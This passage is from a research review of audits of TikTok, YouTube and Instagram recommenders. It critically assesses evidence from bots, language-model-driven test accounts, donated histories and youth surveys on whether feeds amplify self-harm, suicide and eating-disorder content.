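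The calculation assumes that the system uses only the latest batch. If it used all the batches, the feed would take longer to reach the same level.

The viewer's behaviour matters at least as much as the shape of the curve. If she watches half of the sad videos and skips the rest, they settle at about 17% of her feed under both the straight line and the flattening curve. So a system that over-responds at every step can still produce a fairly stable feed for someone who skips some sad videos. These data can't show where the increase would stop for someone who never skips one.

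### Counterfactual bots on YouTube

Some of the best evidence that recommendations follow viewers' preferences comes from research on political videos on long-form YouTube. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary audits can't show whether a recommender is responsible for what people watch. A bot that follows recommendations may end up with extreme videos, but a real person with the same history might have found equally extreme ones on their own, so the recommender is responsible only for the difference between the two.

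To separate the algorithm's effect from the user's choices, the researchers used the viewing histories of real Americans from a panel of desktop users. They picked 125 histories of 120 videos each, 93 of them from a group with far-right viewing habits. Four bots watched the first 60 videos of each history, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the rest of the history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, with one playing the "up next" video, another a random video from the sidebar, and the third a random video from the homepage.

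The bots that followed YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for people who watched centrist videos, grew with the number of far-right videos in the history, and stayed about the same over the 60 videos. It was larger after a burst of far-right viewing, the opposite of what would happen if the system overreacted to bursts, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that bursts signal a change in what the person wants.

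In a second experiment, bots with a far-right watch history switched to replaying a centrist's. After 30 to 40 more videos, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar. On the homepage, a few still appeared after 90, and a longer far-right history slowed the change.

The copied histories stand for what people prefer, but YouTube was already recommending videos to those people when they built up their histories. If the site had spent months steering someone toward far-right channels, the later videos in the history would reflect this, and the experiment would count it as the person's own taste. The bots can therefore show only the recommender's behavior over the next 60 videos, not its earlier influence on the viewer.

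Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) list other limits in the study's preprint. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the partisanship scores applied to whole channels, not single videos. YouTube had also changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce borderline content, so the result may not hold for earlier years.

Part of the apparent contrast between YouTube's recommender, which seems to moderate, and TikTok's, which seems to amplify, may come from the baseline. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared the recommendations with videos that a person had chosen to watch, while Amnesty compared them with everything in the account's history, including videos it had skipped. Sad videos therefore made up more than 4.9% of what the account chose to watch, perhaps much more. If they made up more than 13%, TikTok's feed would also appear to moderate when measured the way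 the YouTube study did.

### The amplification paradox

Studies of YouTube seemed to contradict each other. Bots that blindly followed recommendations drifted toward extreme videos, yet records of real users suggested that recommendations weren't the main route to such videos. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues called this the amplification paradox and tried to explain it with the simulation described earlier.

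Each simulated user has a fixed taste for each item, called its utility. The recommender doesn't know these tastes. It finds the ten users whose past choices are most similar and suggests what they consumed. To define amplification, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues calculate what the user would choose with no recommender at all:

expected share of a topic = utility of the topic's items ÷ utility of all items

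If a topic should make up 25% of a user's choices but makes up 50%, the system has amplified it. Only the users who picked at random drifted toward the most extreme topics, because those topics appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues offer this as proof that such an explanation is possible, not as a realistic model of YouTube, and they ran it with one set of parameters. Tastes never change in the model, so a recommender can't make anyone want darker material by showing it to them. This is a serious omission for mental health. Maëlle, an 18-year-old in France interviewed by Amnesty, began with a song that touched her. She said that what she watched grew darker bit by bit until death no longer seemed such a bad idea. She had already begun to self-harm, so her story can't prove that the feed changed her, but a model with fixed tastes excludes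 that possibility by assumption.

### When the next video plays without a click

Viewers on YouTube's desktop site can ignore alarming thumbnails in the sidebar, but a short-video feed doesn't offer that choice. Zhao and colleagues recorded two real people seeing 1,719 videos on short-video apps. All but three videos counted as watched, though half of those were watched for only about five to seven seconds or less. These viewers expressed their preferences almost entirely through how long they watched each video.

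The "up next" bot comes closest to this. It played whatever YouTube put first and still ended up with milder videos than the real person. That is a reason to doubt that a recommender left to itself moves toward extreme videos, and it fits Amnesty's 2023 accounts, whose feeds didn't fill with darker terms while they rewatched everything on the broad list. But the bot had no moods, so it couldn't linger on a video about suicide and prompt the system to send another.

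The amplification paradox applies less well to TikTok, where a viewer can refuse a video only after it has started. This probably works well enough for most viewers, because they swipe away and the feed adjusts. But if a distressed teenager keeps watching, the system records the same interest as if she had chosen the video from a menu.

Repeating the YouTube experiment on TikTok would address the question more directly. Researchers could replay the first half of a real teenager's history on two accounts. They would then keep copying her lingering and skipping on one account, and watch every video for the same length of time on the other. If the second feed showed as much self-harm, depression and suicide content as the first, her choices in the second half couldn't be the main reason for it.

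## Accounts driven by language models

Some auditors now use a language model to decide what an account watches, because multimodal models can process a video's images as well as its text. Accounts that replay an old watch history can't react when the feed serves something new, and keyword scripts can react only to captions and hashtags.

### How a model chooses what to watch

In the TikTok audit by Jamie and colleagues, the software took a screenshot of each video as it played and sent it to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model extracted the caption, the hashtags and any text on the screen, generated a short description of the picture, and classified the video as related to mental health or not. The software then let the video play or swiped to the next one. The model usually took about five seconds to respond, so even an unwanted video stayed on screen for about seven seconds.

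Pecher and colleagues gave their model a transcript of the speech instead of a screenshot, along with the caption and on-screen text. A transcript includes spoken words that a screenshot misses, but it captures nothing from a silent video of someone crying. On X, Morosini and colleagues gave each account's model a description of an invented person, based on census data and a survey of political types, and let it choose whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. In the mental health audit, the model only labelled videos, and a fixed rule determined how the account responded. This approach is less lifelike, but it makes the accounts' behaviour easier to describe and repeat.

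Jamie and colleagues tested how much the screenshot helps by removing inputs from the model. With only captions and hashtags, its F1 score fell by more than half. In their appendix, they attribute this to false alarms and report a precision of 23% and a recall of 77%, but these two figures look swapped. The results for two versions that kept the screenshot imply that the sample had 43 relevant videos. The four versions without it would each have had to flag exactly 43 videos to produce the published figures, which is hard to believe. If precision and recall are swapped for those four, the model using only captions and hashtags flagged only 13 videos, 10 of them among the 43 relevant ones. The main weakness of hashtag matching would then be the videos it misses, as it was for Amnesty International's keyword list.

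### Thirty accounts in one week

Jamie and colleagues published their audit in May 2026 in the proceedings of ICWSM, an academic conference on social media. They opened 30 new accounts in the United States and ran them from 1 to 7 January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases expressing distress and half for phrases asking for help, and each watched 14 of the results. Every account then scrolled through 40 videos a day in the feed. None liked anything or followed anyone, so watch time was the only signal they gave the feed after the searches.

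The accounts followed one of three rules, with five accounts for each combination of rule and search:

| Rule | Time on mental health videos | Time on other videos | Mental health share after distress searches | Mental health share after help searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | about 32 seconds | about 7 seconds | 45% | 45% |
| Passive | 6–8 seconds | 6–8 seconds | 20% | 16% |
| Avoidant | about 7 seconds | about 32 seconds | 13% | 11% |

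An account's behavior after searching mattered far more than its search terms. The engaged accounts also needed only about 12 minutes of scrolling a day at these speeds, or less than an hour and a half over the whole week. The average American viewer watches TikTok for about as long as that weekly total in a single day.

The model's labels both steer the accounts and measure the result, as the keyword list did in Amnesty's audit. In a comparison with a person's labels on 100 videos, the model flagged every mental health video, but only 63% of the videos it flagged were about mental health. The researchers had instructed it to answer yes in unclear cases. So the engaged accounts also lingered on many unrelated videos, and the 45% includes some of these.

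In a sample of 100, a precision of 63% most likely means 12 correct flags out of 19, because 19% is close to the share the model flagged across the whole audit. The model would then have wrongly flagged 7 of the 88 irrelevant videos, or 8%. Correcting for false alarms at that rate lowers the mental health share to about 41% for engaged accounts, 11% for passive ones and 4% for avoidant ones. If the counts were instead 24 out of 38, the corrected shares would be about 33% for engaged accounts and zero for the others. The difference between lingering and not lingering remains in both cases, but the low figures could be mostly error.

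Another comparison in the appendix suggests that the model applied the label loosely. When Jamie and colleagues sorted videos by topic, the share about mental health was only 2.3 percentage points higher in the engaged accounts' feeds than in the passive accounts' feeds, and the share about emotional distress was 2.1 points higher. The gap was about 27 points by the main measure. Perhaps many of the videos that the model flagged touched on mental health but were mainly about something else.

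### The trace of a single day's searches

Jamie and colleagues conclude that one day of searching has a lasting effect on the feed. Mental health videos became much rarer on the second day for the passive and avoidant accounts, but they never disappeared.

The drop is convincing, but it is less clear whether the remaining videos resulted from the search, because all 30 accounts had searched. Five accounts that scrolled without searching first would have shown how many mental health videos a new user gets anyway.

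The avoidant accounts were also slow to skip unwanted videos, spending about seven seconds on each because they had to wait for the model's answer. A person who swipes after one second sends a clearer signal and might rid the feed of more such videos.

It is also hard to tell how fast the engaged accounts' feeds changed. In the appendix, "sensitive" content made up 31% to 36% of what all the accounts saw on the first day and about 42% of what engaged accounts saw by the seventh. If those figures cover only the feed, the rise was modest, and most of the gap between the groups opened because the other feeds came to show less of this content. But the first-day figure may include the 14 search results, as some of the audit's other totals do. If it does, and all 14 were sensitive, the feed began at only 7% to 14%, and the rise was steep.

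### Survival curves and random exposure

Between 98.5% and 100% of sessions reached a potentially harmful video within the first 40 videos, but random exposure could also produce this result. The last column below shows how many sessions would still have had no such video after ten videos in a random feed with the same overall share of them.

| Accounts | Potentially harmful share of all videos | Sessions still clear after 10 videos | Expected if random |
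|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 16.0% | 15.7% | 17% |
| Avoidant | 10.3% | 32.4% | 34% |
| Engaged | 22.5% | 28.6% | 8% |

For passive and avoidant accounts, the curves almost exactly match what chance would produce. Among avoidant sessions, 13% were still clear after 20 videos, against an expected 11%. These curves show no sign that the feed escalated during a session.

The engaged accounts reached their first harmful video later than expected by chance, even though they saw more harmful videos overall. The harmful videos must have been bunched together, either in certain sessions or later within a session. Six such videos in a row may affect a viewer differently from six spread over an hour. The curve can't show which kind of bunching it was, because it records only when each account reached its first harmful video.

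### Harm rates that don't add up

The potentially harmful category is broad. It covers suicide and self-harm, self-diagnosis, misinformation, and "toxic positivity", meaning relentlessly upbeat videos that dismiss real distress or discourage people from getting professional help. Toxic positivity and self-diagnosis were the two largest parts, with suicide and self-harm slightly behind. A video telling depressed people to think positively may be bad advice, but it isn't what most people have in mind when they talk about rabbit holes.

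The labels are also unreliable. GPT-4o-mini assigned them afterwards from text it had extracted from each video, and its F1 score for harm was about 65 against one person's judgement. The sample was too small to test the four parts separately, so nobody knows how well the model recognised videos about suicide.

A more serious problem is that the appendix gives two harm rates for the same accounts that can't both be right as described. For engaged accounts that had searched for distress, 27.2% of videos were potentially harmful with search results included, and 41.9% in the feed alone. An average session had 40 videos from the feed and two from searches. If 41.9% of the 40 were harmful, that is about 17 videos, so the rate for the whole session would have to be at least about 40%.

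The two rates also lead to opposite conclusions about asking for help:

| Engaged accounts | Harmful share, whole session | Harmful share, feed only |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for distress | 27.2% | 41.9% |
| Searched for help | 17.8% | 42.9% |

Asking for help reduced potentially harmful videos by a third on the first measure but made no difference on the second. According to the appendix, the main text uses the feed-only rate. That conflicts with the main text's statement that engaged accounts which asked for help received more supportive videos than harmful ones, which is impossible if 43% of the feed was harmful and only 45% was about mental health. The whole-session rates are more plausible. The feed-only column closely resembles the curve for sensitive content, so it may contain the figures for that broader label by mistake.

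If the whole-session rates are right, the search changed the mix of videos that engaged accounts saw but not the share that was harmful. The evidence is weaker for the other accounts. The harm rates after the two kinds of search differed by only 6 percentage points for passive accounts and 3 for avoidant ones, and most of that difference could come from the search results themselves, which made up about 5% of everything the accounts watched.

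### Looking for the worst case

Auditors can also test how far a feed will shift when someone deliberately pushes it. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to do this with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The auditor picks a topic and a mood, such as mental health and sadness. After each action, the software scores the next video by how close it comes to that target. Over thousands of videos, it should learn which actions move the feed toward the target most efficiently.

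Watching thousands of videos was impractical. Le and colleagues estimate that 1,000 would take at least eight hours, and TikTok's bot detection interrupted long sessions. Their live tests instead used a fixed rule, in which the account liked videos that matched the target and skipped the rest. The published results therefore don't show what a learned strategy could achieve.

There were eight runs, including a control that only scrolled. Liking pet videos tripled the number of pet videos in the feed compared with the control, and liking sports videos doubled the number of sports videos. When the account targeted sad videos on any topic, the feed hardly differed from the control. Targeting sad videos on a specific topic produced 1.5 to 2 times as many matching videos as the control. For sad videos about mental health, the feed had twice as many as the control after about 125 videos and three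 times as many by the end, even though the account skipped everything in the last stretch.

The result for sadness alone suggests that TikTok's feed follows topics more readily than moods. This would make sense if the system treats videos as similar when the same people watch them, since more people watch one cat video after another than watch sad videos about cats, weather and football. If so, the feed might build on a low mood only when it is tied to a subject, such as breakups or depression. But this was a single run, and the mood classifier counted anger and violence as negative along with sadness.

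A worst-case search looks for the most harmful feed an app can produce, while a test of typical use measures what users ordinarily see. If 999 of 1,000 ways of using an app lead to a feed with 1% self-harm videos and one leads to a feed with 60%, a perfect worst-case search would report 60% and a test of typical use would report about 1%. Both would be correct. A regulator checking whether a platform's limit on self-harm videos ever fails needs the worst-case figure. Someone estimating how many teenagers are at risk needs the typical figure, along with how many teenagers behave in the unusual way. A search that finds no harmful feed is weak evidence that none exists, because it may have missed the behaviour that leads to one.

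### Accounts with a child's age

TikTok says it restricts some content for users under 18. An auditor can test this by running accounts that behave identically but state different ages.

Morosini and colleagues used a language model to run 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024, 80 for each of 14 invented people. The model had the same instructions for all 80 accounts in a group, but the researchers randomly changed the age, gender or location that X could see for some of them. On average, these changes had almost no effect on the feed. But for some of the invented people, significant effects appeared about twice as often as expected by chance, and in different directions. An audit that reports only averages could therefore miss a protection that applies only to some kinds of user.

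*Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025) compared children's and adults' accounts by running 20 scripted accounts on TikTok's website in Italy. Half had a stated age of 13 and half had a stated age just over 18. Each account scrolled through 88 videos a day for four days without showing interest in any of them. GPT-4o, working only from the videos' written descriptions, labelled a median of 2.3% of the videos harmful for the younger accounts and 3.4% for the adults. One account of each age searched for risky subjects, and 28% of the videos returned were harmful for both.

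Xue and colleagues conclude that the two age groups saw much the same content, but their human reviewers found a difference. Three Italian speakers watched 50 videos from each group, half of them from searches, and judged 15 of the younger group's videos and 26 of the adults' harmful. If the videos were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

The model may have been too weak to detect a difference between the younger and older accounts. If it flagged videos in this sample about as often as in the full data, it flagged around 16 of the 100. Only 59% of its flags were correct, so it found roughly 9 of the 41 harmful videos and wrongly flagged about 7 of the other 59. At that accuracy, a real difference of 22 percentage points would show up as about two. The model's near-identical percentages are therefore poor evidence that TikTok didn't protect the younger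 accounts, though the human labels don't prove that it did, because half of them cover search results from just one account of each age.

*Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern. The researchers managed a few accounts with stated ages of 13 and 18, watched each English-language video for about 20 seconds, and labelled the videos themselves. On some accounts they only scrolled, and on others they also searched between stretches of scrolling.

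| Potentially harmful share | Age 13 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, scrolling only | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| TikTok, with searches | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| YouTube Shorts, scrolling only | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| YouTube Shorts, with searches | 8.0% | 8.3% |

On Instagram, where the accounts only scrolled, the younger ones also saw more.

The largest gap was on YouTube, which required a parent to choose a level of restriction for the younger accounts. The researchers chose the loosest level to imitate a child with little parental supervision. That choice is reasonable, but it means the 15% doesn't measure how well YouTube's stricter settings work. Loose settings also don't explain why a 13-year-old's account would see more harmful videos than an adult's.

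Chance differences between individual accounts might explain the difference between ages. The younger YouTube accounts that searched, including for risky subjects, saw about half as many harmful videos as those that only scrolled. Such searches have no obvious way of making a feed safer, so that gap may be due to chance, and chance could produce a similar gap between accounts with different stated ages. The labelling could also have contributed. Each researcher handled a separate set of accounts, and a second person checked only the videos that the first had marked harmful. A stricter researcher would therefore make an account's feed look worse, and nobody would catch the harmful videos that a more lenient one had missed.

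Most of the harmful videos were mild and had little to do with suicide. When the TikTok accounts only scrolled, the mental health category, which also covered eating disorders and dangerous challenges, made up 1.7% of the videos shown to younger accounts and 0.7% of those shown to adult accounts. Eltaher and colleagues rated none of the younger accounts' videos in this category as highly severe.

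Saffari and Pierri offer a possible explanation for the conflicting results. They ran three TikTok accounts for each of four ages in each country, and split the harmful videos into those that TikTok allows only for adults, such as sexually suggestive ones, and those it bans for everyone. When the accounts only scrolled, adults-only videos rose from 17% of the feed at age 13 to 27% at age 40 in Italy, and from 9% to 25% in Sweden, as expected if age limits have some effect. Banned videos were no rarer for children. The Swedish accounts with a stated age of 13 had the highest share of banned videos of any group, at 15%. An auditor who combines the two kinds can find more harm for adults, more for children or no difference, depending on the mix. Content that promotes suicide or self-harm is banned at every age, so keeping it away from a 13-year-old depends mainly on moderators finding it.

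None of these comparisons tested accounts that lingered on sad videos, so they did not trigger TikTok's safeguard against feeds filling with sadness. The feeds of a 13-year-old and a 19-year-old could look equally safe when both users scroll past everything, but differ greatly once they start to linger.

A separate mode for children can work better than adjusting the ordinary feed, but only if children use it. In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai with accounts posing as teenagers. Their classifier marked 6% of the 186,727 videos they analysed as potentially harmful to teenagers, and the rate didn't depend on which teenage age the account gave. They found no such videos with the apps' Youth Mode switched on. But only 30% to 41% of the 683 Chinese adolescents they surveyed used it, and those who didn't mainly thought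 it unnecessary or too restrictive.

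## Records and reports from real users

Test accounts follow instructions, so they don't reproduce the way real teenagers get bored, change their minds and put the phone down. To learn what feeds show real people, researchers can ask users for the records that platforms hold on them, or ask what they remember seeing. With either method, researchers can't control what the viewer does, but they can cover hundreds or thousands of people, while most audits of sad videos have used only a few accounts.

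### What a donated history contains

European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. The big platforms provide it as a file that users can download and donate to researchers. With these files, researchers don't have to rely on people's impressions of their own online behaviour, which can be wrong, as *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) points out.

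For each video, TikTok's file gives only a link and the time the user started watching, according to *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025). Researchers have to look up what the video was about and infer how long the user watched it. If one video started at 20:00:00 and the next at 20:00:12, the user spent at most 12 seconds on the first. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) compares these gaps with video lengths to estimate how much of each video the user watched. The method can't detect whether the user was paying attention or had left the video playing, and it fails for the last video before a break.

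Analysis & Numbers' *What the Tech Giants don’t want you to know* (2025), a Danish study of donations from 219 people with a median age of 20, found large differences between platforms:

| Platform | Does the file list the videos the user saw? | How far back? |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Yes | To the opening of the account |
| TikTok | Yes | About a year |
| Instagram | No, only actions such as likes and messages | Not applicable |

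The Danish researchers collected 104 donations from Instagram users but could not analyse what any of those users had seen. Donations therefore can't yet show whether Instagram Reels has rabbit holes. TikTok's record is too short for a 20-year-old to donate the feed she had at 13, so studying the feeds of 13-year-olds requires donations from children of about that age.

TikTok's file also omits clicks on "Not Interested", according to iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025). As in other audits, researchers can't look up videos that have since been removed.

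The biggest gap in donated histories is that they list only the videos the feed showed, not the others it might have shown at each moment or what would have come next if the user had swiped away. They can show concentration, and intensification if someone labels the videos for severity. They are much weaker evidence of amplification, because the viewer's interest and the feed may have changed together.

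Few people agree to donate their data. *Studying Behavioral Addiction* invited 1,590 survey participants, of whom 430 signed up. Of those, 203 later dropped out, probably over privacy, leaving at most 227 (14%). Someone whose history is full of videos about suicide may be especially reluctant to share it, which would make feeds look safer than they are. But people who are fed up with their feeds may be more willing to volunteer, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

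Averages across donors can also hide a few feeds with a lot of harmful content. Analysis & Numbers coded 1,000 random TikTok videos from their donors' feeds and judged 2% potentially harmful, counting violence, discrimination and all other kinds of harm. The TikTok data came from 97 people. If 40% of one donor's feed were harmful and she watched as much as the others, she would add only 0.4 percentage points to the average. So the 2% is good evidence that most videos in these feeds were harmless, but it can't rule out that a few donors were in rabbit holes.

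### How much of a feed follows past behaviour

In an early data donation study, *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much of a TikTok feed responds to the user. They used histories from 347 people and analysed the first 1,000 videos from each of the 220 who had that many. They counted a video as personalised if it was linked to the user's past, for example if it shared a creator with one of the previous 50 videos, or a hashtag with one of those 50 that the user had liked or watched to the end.

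Slightly more than half of the videos passed this test. Some would pass by chance because popular hashtags are so common, so the researchers also shuffled videos between users. About 20% of the shuffled videos still passed. Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that TikTok based 30% to 50% of its recommendations on users' interests. The share was stable after about the first 100 videos, so these feeds generally did not keep becoming more personalised. But the test covers all of a user's interests together, so one topic could have crowded out the others without changing the share.

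The study also concludes that likes and follows drive personalisation more than watch time does, which conflicts with the Wall Street Journal's emphasis on lingering. The quarter of users with the most personalised feeds liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% in the least personalised quarter. This comparison is partly circular, because a user who likes 14% of videos has about seven liked videos among the last 50, while one who likes 3% has one or two. The first user's feed will therefore contain more matches to a liked video even if TikTok ignores likes.

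These results describe an older version of TikTok, because the comparison accounts ran in December 2022 and January 2023. In 2025, Mosnar and colleagues compared their own test accounts with this range and found that the accounts fell at the lower end.

### How many skips cancel one view

The Washington Post used donated histories to examine whether mental health videos are harder to get rid of than other videos. It analysed nearly 900 American TikTok users who had been shown 14.8 million videos in total, and sorted the videos into topics by keywords in the speech and on-screen text. *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025), the Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of the article, explains the method. For each video on a topic, the Post counted the videos on that topic among the previous 50 and among the next 50. It then averaged the change separately for videos users watched almost to the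 end and videos they skipped.

It took 1.3 skips to cancel the effect of one full view of a video about cats or politics, and 2.2 skips for a video about mental health. If these effects simply add up, a user who watches more than 31% of the mental health videos she gets and skips the rest will see more of them over time. The threshold for cat videos is 43%, so a user who watched 37% of each would gradually see fewer cat videos and more mental health videos.

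This is the best evidence so far that real users have more trouble escaping mental health videos than other topics. It doesn't establish that TikTok's software treats the topic differently, because the Post could not control how people skipped. Suppose viewers take five seconds to swipe away from someone in tears but only one second to swipe away from a cat. The system would get a weaker signal of disinterest from the slower skip, so the gap could arise even if it applied the same rule to both topics. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who worked with the Post on related research, suggests another explanation, that people want mental health videos only some of the time. Researchers could test these explanations with cloned accounts that watch and skip videos on both topics with identical timing.

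The category also covers ADHD and autism as well as depression and anxiety, and the ratio doesn't show whether the videos became darker. One donor, a 35-year-old woman, was diagnosed with ADHD after two years of learning about it on TikTok, and said that treatment had changed her life for the better. Afterwards she couldn't get the videos out of her feed, and about one in 11 videos she was shown was about mental health. The topic persisted, but her feed was far from being filled with suicide content.

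A TikTok spokesperson called the Post's method incomplete and said it did not reflect how the recommendation system works. The company has added several controls, including a menu for adjusting how much users see of 12 topics, but mental health isn't one of the 12. A woman with obsessive compulsive disorder told the Post that clicking "Not Interested" no longer seemed to help and that she had to stop using the app for a while. Kaplan and colleagues found that the same button worked well against cooking videos on their test accounts.

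### Recovery videos and harmful ones together

Some donation studies focus on people who are already ill. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared a month of TikTok videos for 42 people with eating disorders and 49 healthy people. The group with eating disorders received 335% more dieting videos and 146% more videos about appearance, according to psychologyperspective's *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*. Ordinary personalisation could produce this gap, but it still shows that the people most at risk from such videos receive far more of them.

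A follow-up, *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026), examined whether videos about recovery arrive separately from those that promote eating disorders. It also covers 42 people, about three-quarters of them with anorexia, so they may be the same participants as in the earlier study. On average, each person received 5,871 videos in a month, including 139 with hashtags about recovery and 39 with hashtags promoting eating disorders.

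People who received more recovery videos usually received more harmful ones too. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put everyone in the same order, was 0.91, and 0.81 after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used TikTok. This fits the audit in which TikTok accounts that had asked for help kept getting potentially harmful videos. But the researchers did not examine the order of the videos, so they can't say whether watching recovery videos led to the harmful ones. Another possible explanation is that people preoccupied with food linger on both.

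Recovery hashtags are also unreliable labels. Griffiths and colleagues watched 250 popular posts with these hashtags and found that half contained something that could reinforce an eating disorder, such as weight comparisons. A platform that promoted every post with a recovery hashtag would therefore promote a lot of harmful material.

The harmful videos were spread very unevenly across participants. They made up no more than 0.3% of the feed for half of the participants, but 20% for one participant. Nobody received more than 157 of these videos in the month, so the participant with the 20% share saw at most about 780 videos in total. A heavier user could see more harmful videos at a much lower percentage, which is a reason to publish both counts and shares.

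### What young people remember seeing

Surveys reach more people than data donations do. The largest recent one comes from the University of Oxford. *Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content* (Bear, Soneson and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from students aged 11 to 18 in 49 English schools and colleges, mostly in Liverpool and Oxfordshire. In early 2025, 28,797 students answered a question about whether they had "come across content about self-harm" on any online platform during the previous month, and 34.5% said they had.

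The survey then asked those students how they had come across it, and let them choose several answers:

| Route | Share of exposed students |
|---|---|
| Appeared in the feed or as a suggestion | 66.2% |
| Embedded in unrelated content | 23.5% |
| Accident, such as a misleading link | 12.1% |
| Shared by someone | 8.1% |
| Searched for it | 7.5% |
| Other | 15.1% |

Most exposed students had therefore not searched for self-harm content. Bear and colleagues acknowledge that the phrase "come across" suggests an accident and may have led some students who had searched for it to answer no. A student also can't know why a video appeared in her feed. Even if she never searched for self-harm, she may have lingered on sad videos the week before.

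The survey measures how often students saw self-harm content, but not whether their feeds escalated toward it. More than half of the exposed students had seen such content only once or twice in the month, and 6% of all respondents had seen it several times. The survey covers every online platform, and the researchers deliberately let students decide what counted as self-harm content, so a video about recovery could count.

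Students who had only searched for the content saw it more often than those who had only come across it unintentionally. Only 30% of the searchers had seen it just once or twice, compared with 59% of the others. Bear and colleagues suggest that searching may lead the algorithm to recommend more of it. This is plausible, but students in greater distress may also search for it more and spend longer watching it, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

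British surveys for the Molly Rose Foundation asked about a wider range of content over a shorter period. In 2025, 37% of 1,897 pupils aged 13 to 17 had seen high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders in the past week, according to the research firm Revealing Reality (2025). Newswav's *Half of girls exposed to harmful content online* reports TikTok's objection that the study "generalises health and wellness content as inherently risky". A year later, with Britain's child-safety rules in force, the figure was 34% overall and 47% among girls, according to the Molly Rose Foundation's *Is the Online Safety Act reducing teens’ exposure to harmful content?* (2026).

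The foundation concludes that little has changed. A small improvement is possible, but the data can't confirm it because the pupils in 2025 came from only 20 schools, and pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other. If the intraclass correlation were 0.02, the margin of error on the 37% alone would be nearly four percentage points.

Interviews show how viewers experience changes in their feeds. For *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) spoke to 17 people in the UK, aged 18 to 25, who had experienced disordered eating. Griffiths and colleagues recount that the themes included "View One, See More" and "From Helpful to Unhelpful", and that people described one video about recovery leading to a series of harmful ones. Stevie Chancellor of the University of Minnesota, whom the Post interviewed, has called TikTok's supply of mental health videos a "runaway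 train". Luis and Maëlle gave Amnesty International similar accounts, and eleven French families are now trying to hold TikTok responsible for their children's worsening health.

People who agree to such interviews have usually had a strong experience, so their stories can't show how common such experiences are. But they reveal things a viewing record can't, such as whether a person wanted the videos, regretted watching them or tried to make them stop.

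### Molly Russell's Instagram

Molly Russell's death in 2017 drew more attention to this subject than any other death, but it involved Instagram before the app introduced its short-video feed, Reels, in 2020. Newswav reports that the coroner at the 2022 inquest attributed her death to self-harm and said she had been suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content".

Her record is unusual because it covers one child's activity over a long period. She saved, liked or shared roughly 16,000 Instagram posts in her last six months, and about 2,000 of them (13%) related to suicide, depression or self-harm. That is roughly 11 of nearly 90 posts a day. A researcher who sampled 20 posts from an average day's activity would find only two or three, and might not think the account was in a rabbit hole. The figures leave out posts that she saw without reacting, so they don't show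 what share of her whole feed was about these subjects.

The 13% was calculated without separating posts that Instagram recommended from posts by accounts she had chosen to follow. Instagram had been ranking its main feed by algorithm since 2016, so its software probably affected what she saw, but the percentage doesn't measure how much. Meta argued at the inquest that people should be able to express suicidal thoughts, but that defence doesn't address how many such posts one child saw.

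The coroner's finding is a judgement about one death, and it cites depression as well as online content. We can't infer from it how often such content contributes to a death, or whether a short-video feed is more dangerous than Instagram was in 2017.

### Whether exposure causes harm

People who see self-harm content are more distressed than people who don't, but this would be true even if the content had no effect. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers, 100 are severely distressed. Half of the distressed teenagers see self-harm content, compared with a fifth of the rest. Whether or not they see it, 20% of the distressed teenagers and 2% of the others go on to harm themselves. About 6% of those who see the content harm themselves, compared with 3% of those who don't, so the content appears to double the risk even though it has no effect.

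Distressed people are more likely to seek self-harm and suicide content. *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?* reports a national survey in which young people who had experienced suicidal thoughts, self-harm or suicide had about seven times the odds of having searched for it and 2.7 times the odds of having seen it.

A study that follows people over time can better show whether exposure came before a mental health problem. Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and Banyard (2026), in *Trajectories of Persistent Exposure to Self-Harm–Encouraging Websites and Subsequent Mental Health Outcomes*, surveyed 2,197 Americans aged 13 to 22 twice, about a year apart. They asked about websites that encourage suicide, self-injury or extreme dieting, and left participants to decide whether social media counted. To reduce the risk of reverse causation, the researchers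 looked only at people who did not report the outcome in the first survey, and adjusted for depression and anxiety.

Among people who had reported no recent self-injury, an estimated 26% of those exposed at both surveys reported self-injury at the second, compared with 10% of those never exposed. For suicidal thoughts, the figures were 33% and 21%. These large differences remained after the adjustments.

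Three details weaken the case that the websites caused these problems. First, the questions about self-injury and suicidal thoughts covered only the previous two weeks, so someone with a long history of self-harm could be recorded as not having the problem at the start. Second, the researchers measured later exposure in the same survey as the outcome, and someone who began to self-harm during the year may have looked for the websites afterwards. Third, people who reported exposure only in the first survey, clearly before the outcome, showed no significant increase in any of the problems. The harm may fade once exposure stops, or continuing distress may explain both the viewing and the self-harm. That group had only 176 people, so the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

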